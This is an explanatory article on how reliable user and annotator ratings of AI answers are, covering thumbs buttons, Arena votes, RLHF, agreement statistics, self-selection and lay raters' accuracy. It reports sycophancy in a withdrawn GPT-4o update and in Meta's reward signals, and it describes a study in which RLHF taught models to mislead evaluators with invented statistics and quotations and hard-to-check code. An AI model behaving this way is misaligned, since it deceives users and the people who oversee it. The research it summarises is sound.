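# How reliable user ratings of AI answers are, and how providers judge the raters

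## What ratings do AI providers collect, and what would make them reliable?

Companies that run AI assistants ask people, called raters, to judge the answers. A user of ChatGPT or Claude can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. A visitor to a comparison site can read two answers side by side and pick the better one. A paid annotator may compare hundreds of such pairs under written instructions. Providers use these ratings to monitor a product, decide which version of a model to release and train the next version. They need human raters because much of what people ask for, such as a cover letter, a summary or advice about a quarrel with a landlord, has no single correct answer.

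The same person may rate the same answer differently on another day, and a thousand people may agree on a rating and be wrong. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of individual inconsistency but doesn't correct errors that raters share.

### Where the ratings come from

The thumbs button is the cheapest source of ratings because the provider doesn't pay the raters. It also covers the questions that people actually ask, but few users press it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. It found that users had pressed "dislike" 65 times, compared with 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 complaints. Hong and colleagues argue that users rarely press the button because it does almost nothing to help them finish their task.

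A thumbs rating can also give the provider a conversation to train on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation if a user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on business customers' chats by default, but it stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects the user but presumably makes it harder to check whether one person's ratings are consistent.

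Some products offer other buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method developed at Meta that relies on the heart-shaped "love" reaction. The paper gives three reasons for the choice: hearts are rare but still numerous enough for training, they are hard to misread, and they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether people come back.

All of this is explicit feedback, in which the user deliberately judges the answer. Implicit feedback is behavior that the provider interprets as a judgment. It covers far more sessions and requires no extra effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who shares an answer may admire it or may be complaining about it. In a case from *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a person searched for "Conference poster layout", looked at the AI-written overview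 for 42.6 seconds, then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The long look might mean that the overview was too wordy, but the new search suggests that the person had taken its advice about the layout and moved on to colors.

A comment or reply contains more information than a simple rating. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a classification that separates praising the answer, rephrasing the request, objecting without explaining, supplying the correction and asking for something missing. A person or another model has to read and sort the comments and replies.

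The remaining sources use pairwise votes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with ratings, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers and asked which one the user preferred. The answers were very close in content, so a choice between them is mostly noise. Public comparison sites ask for the same kind of vote. On Arena, the best known of these sites, a visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, and only votes cast before that count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the founders chose comparisons over grades because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale. By June 2026 Arena counted over 10 million monthly users and 82 million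 votes. Visitors use the models for free, and the company sells evaluations to developers. That business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Paid annotation costs the most per judgment. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on the total wages for a 2022 project. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Lambert describes a commercial contract of about $500,000, with six weeks of deliveries, as a smaller one, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Paying annotators lets the provider pick the questions, write the instructions, and have three people judge the same pair, which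 never happens by itself when users rate their own conversations. But *Human or Synthetic?* also reports that generating a comparison and having an AI model label it costs only one to two cents, which gives providers a strong incentive to do without human annotators.

### Three uses, with different tolerance for error

Ratings can be less accurate for monitoring than for any other use. A provider that tracks the monthly share of thumbs-up can rely on raters who are too generous, as long as they stay equally generous. In samples of 42,857 rated Claude answers a month, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found 75.7% positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Chance alone rarely makes samples of that size differ by more than about half a percentage point, but the drop could mean either that the answers got worse or that different people had started rating them.

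Choosing between versions is more demanding. In an A/B test, the provider gives a candidate model to a small random group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use as the data the company looks at. Developers can also enter unreleased models on the public comparison site under code names. Random assignment makes the two groups of raters alike, so a general tendency to rate generously cancels out, but a preference for a feature that only one model has still favors that model.

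Rating errors matter most when providers use the ratings for training, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns high ratings, including the raters' mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it flattered users.

Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), show all three uses in one product. The team monitored live traffic for failures and rewrote its annotators' questions in response. It tested each new model for a week, typically on 10% of traffic, with another 10% as the control group. For training, it relied mainly on paid annotators' pairwise choices. It also built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would keep chatting, but used only two of these signals, thumbs-up and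 continuing, and only to help select training examples. User signals stayed noisy however heavily the team filtered them, whereas it could control the quality and mix of the paid data.

### How votes become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on such choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps:

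1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's request.
2. They collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters, so no person needs to look at the answers. The language model then learns whatever the reward model learned from the raters.

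To get from "A is better than B" to a score, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A (1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73). If answer C scores −0.5, the formula predicts that about 73% will prefer B to C and 88% will prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared A and C. Votes are therefore useful even when they cover only some of the possible pairs. Training a reward model means adjusting it until its scores give the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. Public leaderboards fit the same formula with one score per model instead of one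 per answer, so a few thousand votes per model yield a full ranking.

The formula assumes that a single number can stand for everything raters care about. *Lecture 8*, on the textbook's website, lists some of what goes into it: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture and the screen layout. If most raters prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

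A comparison also shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the alternative shown, not how good either answer is. Lambert notes that every answer in a set may be wrong. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Anthropic's early annotators marked their choice on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they favored.

### Reliability, validity and the meanings of "quality"

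Reliability is how consistently the same answer gets the same rating when it is judged again or by someone else. Validity is how well the rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable. Those choices are a valid measure of length, but they are a valid measure of quality only to the extent that longer answers are better.

A developer can measure how consistent an AI judge is by asking it the same question repeatedly. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model vote 32 times on each pair of answers, shuffling the order. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority for that pair, as did 88.1% of the votes on a pair of summaries. They noted that this consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. They used a separate model to score their results, and collected human verdicts to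 check it.

A valid rating would have to measure quality, but "quality" can mean at least four things. For example, suppose a student asks an assistant to solve a homework problem.

- *Correctness*: the solution is right.
- *Usefulness*: the student can follow it and hand it in.
- *Satisfaction now*: the student is pleased and presses thumbs-up.
- *Benefit later*: the student can solve the next such problem alone.

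An answer can have the first three without the fourth, or only the third if the solution is wrong and the student has not noticed. OpenAI calls choosing training signals a difficult question for much this reason. It wants answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules of behavior, and that users like. A thumbs-up most directly measures the last of these. Meta aimed for engagement with its characters from the start, so a rating of how engaging an answer is comes closer to being valid there than it would in a product for medical questions.

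The standard for checking a rating depends on the task. Some answers can be checked directly, such as a sum, a program that has tests, or a poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. For a legal memo or an explanation of a diagnosis, the best available standard is usually an expert's judgment. Experts also disagree with each other, so ordinary raters shouldn't be expected to match one expert more closely than a second expert would. Advice is best judged by its outcome, such as whether the treatment worked or the tenant got the deposit back, but providers seldom learn the outcome. They do see whether the user returns, but people return to things that do them no good, and a user whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back.

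### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence for reliability is inter-rater agreement, and the raw percentage flatters. Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

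Suppose two raters each approve 70% of answers and agree on 80% of them. If they approved at random at those rates, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. If each had approved 90% of answers, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

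Real figures show the same effect. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the authors judged 50 pairs of answers for each task. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness, a kappa of 0.58, and 60% for summaries, a kappa of 0.21. Two AI judges agreed more often on helpfulness, in 84% of comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.44, probably because their verdicts were more lopsided. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but modest agreement is common. The annotators behind Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, which many researchers still use for training, agreed with one another 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if their choices were evenly split between the two positions.

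Disagreement among annotators can hide real improvement in a model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in a set, then tested reward models against the verdicts. Measured against one annotator's verdict, picked at random for each pair, the best of their models that score each answer separately was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a model without the new training. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 71.0% and 66.8%. Both models must have done better partly because unanimous pairs are easier, but the gap between them also grew from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, an improvement that the noise in single verdicts had mostly hidden.

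### What a larger crowd can correct

Three annotators are better than one because their errors tend to cancel. Suppose that one of two answers is right and each rater independently picks it 60% of the time. A majority of 11 raters would be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), and it is the best argument for collecting very large numbers of mediocre ratings.

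This result depends on raters judging independently. If 60% of raters instead prefer the wrong answer, say because it sounds more confident, a majority of 101 raters will pick the wrong answer about 98% of the time, and adding more raters makes that error more likely.

Raters in a pool will usually make some errors independently and share others. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where an attractive mistake misleads most people. Average accuracy is 60%. The majority of 101 such raters is right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so it is right 75% of the time, and adding raters will not raise that. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem, and even make this pool look slightly more reliable than one whose raters err independently and are right 60% of the time on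 every question. Two raters agree on 58% of questions in the pool with the shared error and 52% in the independent pool.

The same holds for scores. We can treat each rating as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that all raters share, and that rater's own noise. Averaging n ratings divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of n but leaves the bias unchanged. If individual ratings on a five-point scale scatter by one point, the average of 100 ratings scatters by a tenth of a point, and the average of 10,000 by a hundredth. If everyone rates answers with neat headings 0.3 points too high, both averages are 0.3 points too high.

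An ordinary confidence interval, such as those Arena publishes beside its scores, describes noise, meaning how far a score might move if similar voters voted again. A provider can estimate this noise from the ratings alone by having several people judge the same answer. To find the bias that raters share, it needs some answers whose quality it knows from a source other than the ratings.

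## Who leaves a rating, and what does a thumbs-up record?

Few providers publish the share of answers that users rate. The available figures vary widely and come mostly from workplace tools, research demos and small trials.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations included a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation, since rating an answer interrupts their work.

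BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in 2022, did better. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of its users left a rating and 19% of conversations contained one, but only about 4% of the bot's messages received one. These percentages all describe the same data, so a response rate means little unless it specifies whether it counts users, conversations or messages.

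Users rate more often when someone asks them to. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a population health data assistant that asked "Was this useful?" about its responses. Its 128 users answered in 13% of 354 chats. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers asked 11 participants for feedback on each completed analysis. The researchers received 96 reports from 111 conversations. Consumer products are unlikely to match that rate.

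### Who bothers to click

Rating an answer brings the user little, so people mostly do it when they feel strongly. In a 2006 study of Amazon reviews, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang called this pattern "brag and moan" because buyers write when a product delights or angers them and otherwise stay silent. *Who's in Charge?* raises the same concern about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude's answers, which may over-represent notably helpful and notably bad answers.

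*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages to chatbots and attributed this to satisfied users simply leaving the conversation. A dissatisfied user who still needs an answer has to send another message.

People who rate answers may differ from other users in other ways, but the evidence is thin. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The survey was distributed partly through forums for AI developers, so these figures may reflect who uses those forums as much as who leaves ratings.

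The BlenderBot data allow a rare check on self-selection because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of both rated and unrated messages. Three crowdworkers voted on each message, and they judged 83% of the bot's messages good. In contrast, about half of users' ratings were thumbs-up. The paper's counts imply that users rated about 7% of the messages the crowdworkers considered bad and about 3% of those the crowdworkers considered good.

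A thumbs-up on BlenderBot also carried little information. Crowdworkers approved of 90% of the messages users had liked, compared with 82.5% of those nobody had rated. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of roughly half the disliked messages. Some of that disagreement may be the crowdworkers' error, since they were reading other people's conversations.

### How self-selection distorts an approval rate

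Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good and satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 5% of the time. The provider receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers were good.

Now suppose the provider gives the assistant a friendlier tone, which doubles the rate at which satisfied users click. The same 800 good answers get 16 thumbs-up and the 200 bad ones still get 10 thumbs-down, so approval rises to 62% even though no answer has improved.

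The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (good answers / bad answers) × (click rate when satisfied / click rate when dissatisfied)

In the example, this is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 before the change and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 after it. The provider sees only the left-hand side. If it doubles, the cause could be better answers or more clicking, and the provider can't tell which from the thumbs. More data wouldn't help, since measured approval would still be 44% with a million answers.

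An A/B test doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a third version keeps the original tone but gets 850 answers right instead of 800. It earns about 8.5 thumbs-up and 7.5 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, for an approval rate of 53%. A provider that picks the version with the highest approval rate will release the friendlier one, at 62%, instead of the more accurate one. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the versions change how often people click. Approval rates are safe for comparing versions only if the ratio of the two click rates is the same for each version.

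An assistant's tone can vary without much effect on what users accomplish. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had people revise their writing with help from assistants that ranged from objective to heavily flattering. The writing improved by an average of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Its final quality did not differ significantly between assistants, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small difference.

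The same arithmetic makes products hard to compare. About 75% of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive in late 2024, compared with 62% of *ClinQueryAgent*'s and about 50% of BlenderBot's. Without the click rates, these figures don't show which product satisfied more of its users. The meaning of a thumbs-down also varies. Of 14 negative ratings that *ClinQueryAgent* examined, six came from people who had asked for something the system was never meant to do.

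### Asking a random sample, and weighting

The most direct remedy is for the provider to ask about randomly chosen answers and get replies from as many of those users as possible. The response rate matters as much as the random choice. If the provider asks about 1,000 random answers but only the usual 1% and 5% of users reply, measured approval is 44% again.

Higher response rates limit the bias from who chooses to reply. Suppose that half of 800 satisfied users and 60% of 200 dissatisfied ones reply. That gives 400 positive and 120 negative replies, or 77% approval, close to the true 80%. If a friendlier tone persuaded every satisfied user to reply, approval would rise only to 87%. With the ordinary thumbs button, the same change would push it to 99%.

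The other remedy, which survey researchers use routinely, is to weight each rating by the inverse of the chance that it would be given. In the original example, each thumbs-up had a 1% chance, so it counts as 100 answers, and each thumbs-down had a 5% chance, so it counts as 20. The weighted totals are 800 and 200, which recovers the true 80%.

A provider can see that users in one country, or on one kind of task, rate more often than others, and can weight for that, but it can't see which of the silent users were satisfied. Weighting by country and task therefore leaves the main distortion in place whenever satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same kind click at different rates. To learn those rates, the provider has to survey people who didn't click. It could then use the results to correct its thumbs data until a change in the tone of the answers or the design of the button made the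 correction out of date.

A provider can also pay people to judge a random sample of conversations, as Meta did with BlenderBot. This removes self-selection but replaces the user's judgment with an outsider's.

### What Meta found in its users' thumbs

Even a thumbs-up from a typical user may not be about the answer it is attached to. Nie and colleagues describe four faults in the feedback signals for Meta's chatbot characters, where the thumbs are emoji reactions to a message. They found the faults while building models to predict these reactions, and they give no figures for how common each one is.

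Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer, and rated the answer that followed instead. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Given a tax question, it would score a long guess above a response that first asks which country's rules apply.

Thumbs-up also clustered at the ends of conversations, where people and characters thank each other and say good night. The prediction model could then learn to associate pleasantries and flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

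The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can exploit this by recognizing the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. The difference can also mislead someone reading a dashboard. If users approve of 90% of replies in one use and 60% in another, and the first use grows from half of the traffic to 70%, overall approval rises from 75% to 81% even though the quality of replies in each use hasn't changed.

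A reaction to one message often reflected how the conversation had gone before it. The prediction models relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. A good answer may get a thumbs-down after three bad ones, or a mediocre answer a thumbs-up after a pleasant exchange.

The thumbs had some value. In a small study, the model that predicted thumbs-up largely agreed with the one trained on paid annotators' choices about which versions of the characters were better. But after an attempt to train on user signals failed, Meta gave them only a supporting role. Its social characters are also an unusual product, and good-night messages are probably less common in a coding tool. But skipped clarifying questions and differences between uses seem likely in any assistant with a thumbs button.

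### Rating before the result is known

A user may need weeks to find out whether an AI-drafted letter to a landlord worked, and by then few people will return to the conversation to change their rating. So a thumbs-up usually records the user's prediction that the answer will help, mixed with how pleasant it was to receive.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared people's likes with changes in their well-being. Participants wrote gratitude letters or reflections with help from AI prompts, and could like or dislike each prompt. Among the 110 who rated at least one, those who liked more of the prompts also reported a better experience, but their well-being didn't change significantly more or less than other participants'. This is only weak evidence that likes and well-being are unrelated, because participants liked nearly 87% of the prompts on average, which leaves little variation,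 and a sample of 110 could easily be too small to detect a modest link.

In a larger experiment from Microsoft Research, ratings and results moved in opposite directions. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 American workers each write two policy or business briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

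For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen people used a planning aid. After they typed a request, the aid prompted them to specify the message, the reader and the result they wanted. It then generated options for the analysis, the structure and the points to consider before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside a document. Everyone wrote the second brief without the aid.

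An AI judge scored each brief from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as argument and feasibility. The judge at first favored headings and other formatting, so the researchers removed them before the final scoring. First briefs written with the aid scored 0.089 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155), a small effect of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. People who had used the aid also scored 0.070 points higher on their second briefs, which they wrote without it.

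Right after the first brief, the same people rated the AI 0.342 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the others did (interval 0.174 to 0.510). They felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. They had spent 28 minutes on the task, while the others had spent 16.

Human raters scored a subset of the briefs and found a larger advantage for the planning aid, 0.44 points on the first brief. But they read the formatted versions, and briefs written with the aid had more headings, so formatting may explain part of the difference. Kewenig and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, but both kinds of judge found an improvement, and the drop in rated helpfulness was clear.

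Self-selection can't explain this result, because the researchers asked everyone for a rating. A provider that surveyed every user and ran a proper A/B test would have concluded that the aid made its assistant worse.

The users were not necessarily mistaken. They spent about 11 extra minutes for a slightly better brief, and someone with a deadline could reasonably call that less helpful. But they gave the rating at the end of the first task, before some of the benefits had appeared. On the second brief, the group that had used the aid wrote clearer and better-structured requests to the AI, scoring 14.4 out of 39 against 11.1 for the others, and took no longer. Three days later, 65% of the aid group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, although only 159 people returned for that test and the estimate is very imprecise.

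### Standards that rise over time

Ratings can also change because raters' standards change. When approval falls, a provider normally can't tell whether its answers got worse or its users became more demanding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated the two effects in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using old votes from Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena when the votes were cast.

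They used only votes on dated versions that the developers had promised not to alter and on models with public weights, so that the models stayed fixed. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They then compared votes on the same pair of models at different times. If voters compared GPT-4's June 2023 version with Claude 2.0 in both October and May, any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

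For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start.

A simple model of a vote explains how both can be true. The voter judges the quality of each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If the better answer meets the threshold, the voter picks it; otherwise, the voter rejects both. Suppose the voter rates answer A 6 out of 10 and answer B 5. The voter picks A if the threshold is 5.5 but rejects both if it is 6.5. A higher threshold therefore increases rejections without changing which answer the voter considers better.

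Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters, identified by network address, for at least a month each, and the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. A change in who votes therefore can't fully explain the falling ratings. That is the usual explanation in research on online reviews when ratings fall for an unchanged product, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones. New voters were also harsher from their first vote the later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards adjust slowly to the general level of AI.

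Harder questions are the most serious alternative explanation, because the data don't include the text of the prompts. The rise persisted, at 1.30 points a month, when Chen and colleagues looked only at short English conversations that a language model had labeled as easy. It also persisted in the periods between changes to the website. The votes don't show whether people raised their standards or got better at spotting flaws, either of which would make the same answer less likely to pass.

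A thumbs-down is an absolute verdict, like "both are bad", so rising standards can affect it in the same way. Suppose a new version would please 3% more users than the old one if standards stayed fixed, but rising standards lower approval by 2 points a month. After two months, the new version will show lower approval than the old one did at its launch. On Arena as a whole, a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 20.6%, up from 19.4% at the start.

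An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions are used by the same population in the same week. For comparisons over longer periods, Chen and colleagues propose keeping some old models in service as a reference. When they tested the idea on 18 fixed models, 17 appeared to have become significantly worse on the raw figures, with an average rise in rejections of 1.40 points a month. After subtracting the monthly change measured on pairs that didn't involve the model being assessed, the average rise was 0.19 points. The correction helps a provider find out whether its model has changed. A provider that wants to know whether people are still satisfied should also keep the uncorrected figure, because users who have come to expect more are less satisfied with the same answer.

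## Can ordinary raters tell a correct answer from a wrong one?

Ordinary raters often recognize a wrong answer when the error is easy to see or they know the subject. They do much worse with errors that take time or training to find. In one experiment, described below, most raters accepted wrong answers that came with a convincing argument.

### Agreement with experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues, the founders of Chatbot Arena, compared its voters with experts. They randomly selected 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

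Voters agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of comparisons. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama contests and 79% of the GPT-3.5 ones, which is about the most agreement anyone could expect from a voter. Chiang and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to questions with no single right answer, and the remaining gap of 5 to 10 points mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

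These figures look better than they are because the contests were lopsided. One expert preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 89% of the Llama contests, so someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with that expert 89% of the time. The actual voters agreed with the expert 73% of the time. Assuming no ties, the published win rates imply a kappa between −0.07 and 0.42 between voters and experts, and about 0.5 and 0.15 between the two experts. These estimates are rough because the sample is small and the paper's main text doesn't explain how it counted ties.

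How ties are counted can change the agreement rate a lot. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, again mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each question, two people who both picked a winner picked the same one 81% of the time. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, agreement fell to 63%. Random guessing would produce 50% and 33%, so the kappas are about 0.62 and 0.45. Leaving out ties removes a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones.

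Many of these verdicts weren't firm. Zheng and colleagues were testing GPT-4 as an automatic judge, and when a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Some of the comparisons were also easy. One model was asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, and it only repeated that the purchases increase the money supply. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on about 70% of votes when two models were close in quality and nearly all votes when one was far better. Leading models are now much closer to each other in quality than GPT-4 was to Llama, so agreement on today's comparisons is probably lower.

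### Tests with a known right answer

To check whether raters are right, researchers must already know which answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two sets of questions for which they knew this.

The first group was 35 people hired from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although reading the whole passage would take about 15. The second group was ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

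The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had worked without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the benchmark, which had an average of 34 per problem.

Each group judged answers from a small model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on ordinary Arena votes.

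| Task and training signal | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Someone guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The readers did only a little better than that before the models had RLHF, and after one of the two kinds of training they did worse. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it increased people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

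Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, since readers used their full three minutes on both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators getting worse, depending on the experiment. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models with true correctness as the reward, their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

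The models' errors were harder to spot after RLHF. Before it, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterward its arguments were consistent, and people found its invented statistics and quotations more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that evaluators could hardly follow, so they relied on their own three to five tests. An incorrect program could pass all of these and still fail the benchmark's tests.

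The programmers also tended to make the same mistakes, which makes a crowd unreliable. Their verdicts correlated 0.63 with one another and 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, but only 0.49 with whether it was correct.

The models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and today's best models would make far fewer mistakes on these tasks. The programming experiment also rewarded the model for passing the kind of simple test that evaluators tended to write, so it targeted a known weakness. The experiment with Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because developers do train on votes like these. Three minutes is also longer than most people spend on an answer before they click on a thumb. But the experiments didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know how much better the readers would have done with 15 minutes.

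### Lay people and medical answers

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom can't test the reply. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged 56% of GPT-3's answers accurate.

In one experiment, 96 people without medical training each judged ten medical answers, written by doctors or by GPT-3, without knowing the source. They judged as valid 95% of the AI answers that physicians had rated accurate, 87% of those rated low in accuracy, and 81% of the doctors' answers. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, because the group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only "maybe". Still, lay readers accepted that group only eight percentage points less often than the accurate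 one. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current model would give far fewer bad answers to such questions.

Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI were biased against them. They rated those answers less accurate than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference.

Lay people did better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about common health problems. Five of the exchanges contained inaccurate advice. On average, 75% of participants accepted a piece of accurate advice as accurate. When the advice was inaccurate, 23% accepted it, about 58% rejected it and the rest were undecided.

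Participants rejected bad advice about heartburn 77% of the time, but bad advice about chest pain only 42% of the time. Their confidence in understanding health information was not significantly linked to their overall trust in the chatbot's advice. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician's review, and had asked an AI tool to write inaccurate advice. Errors made on request may be easier to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes.

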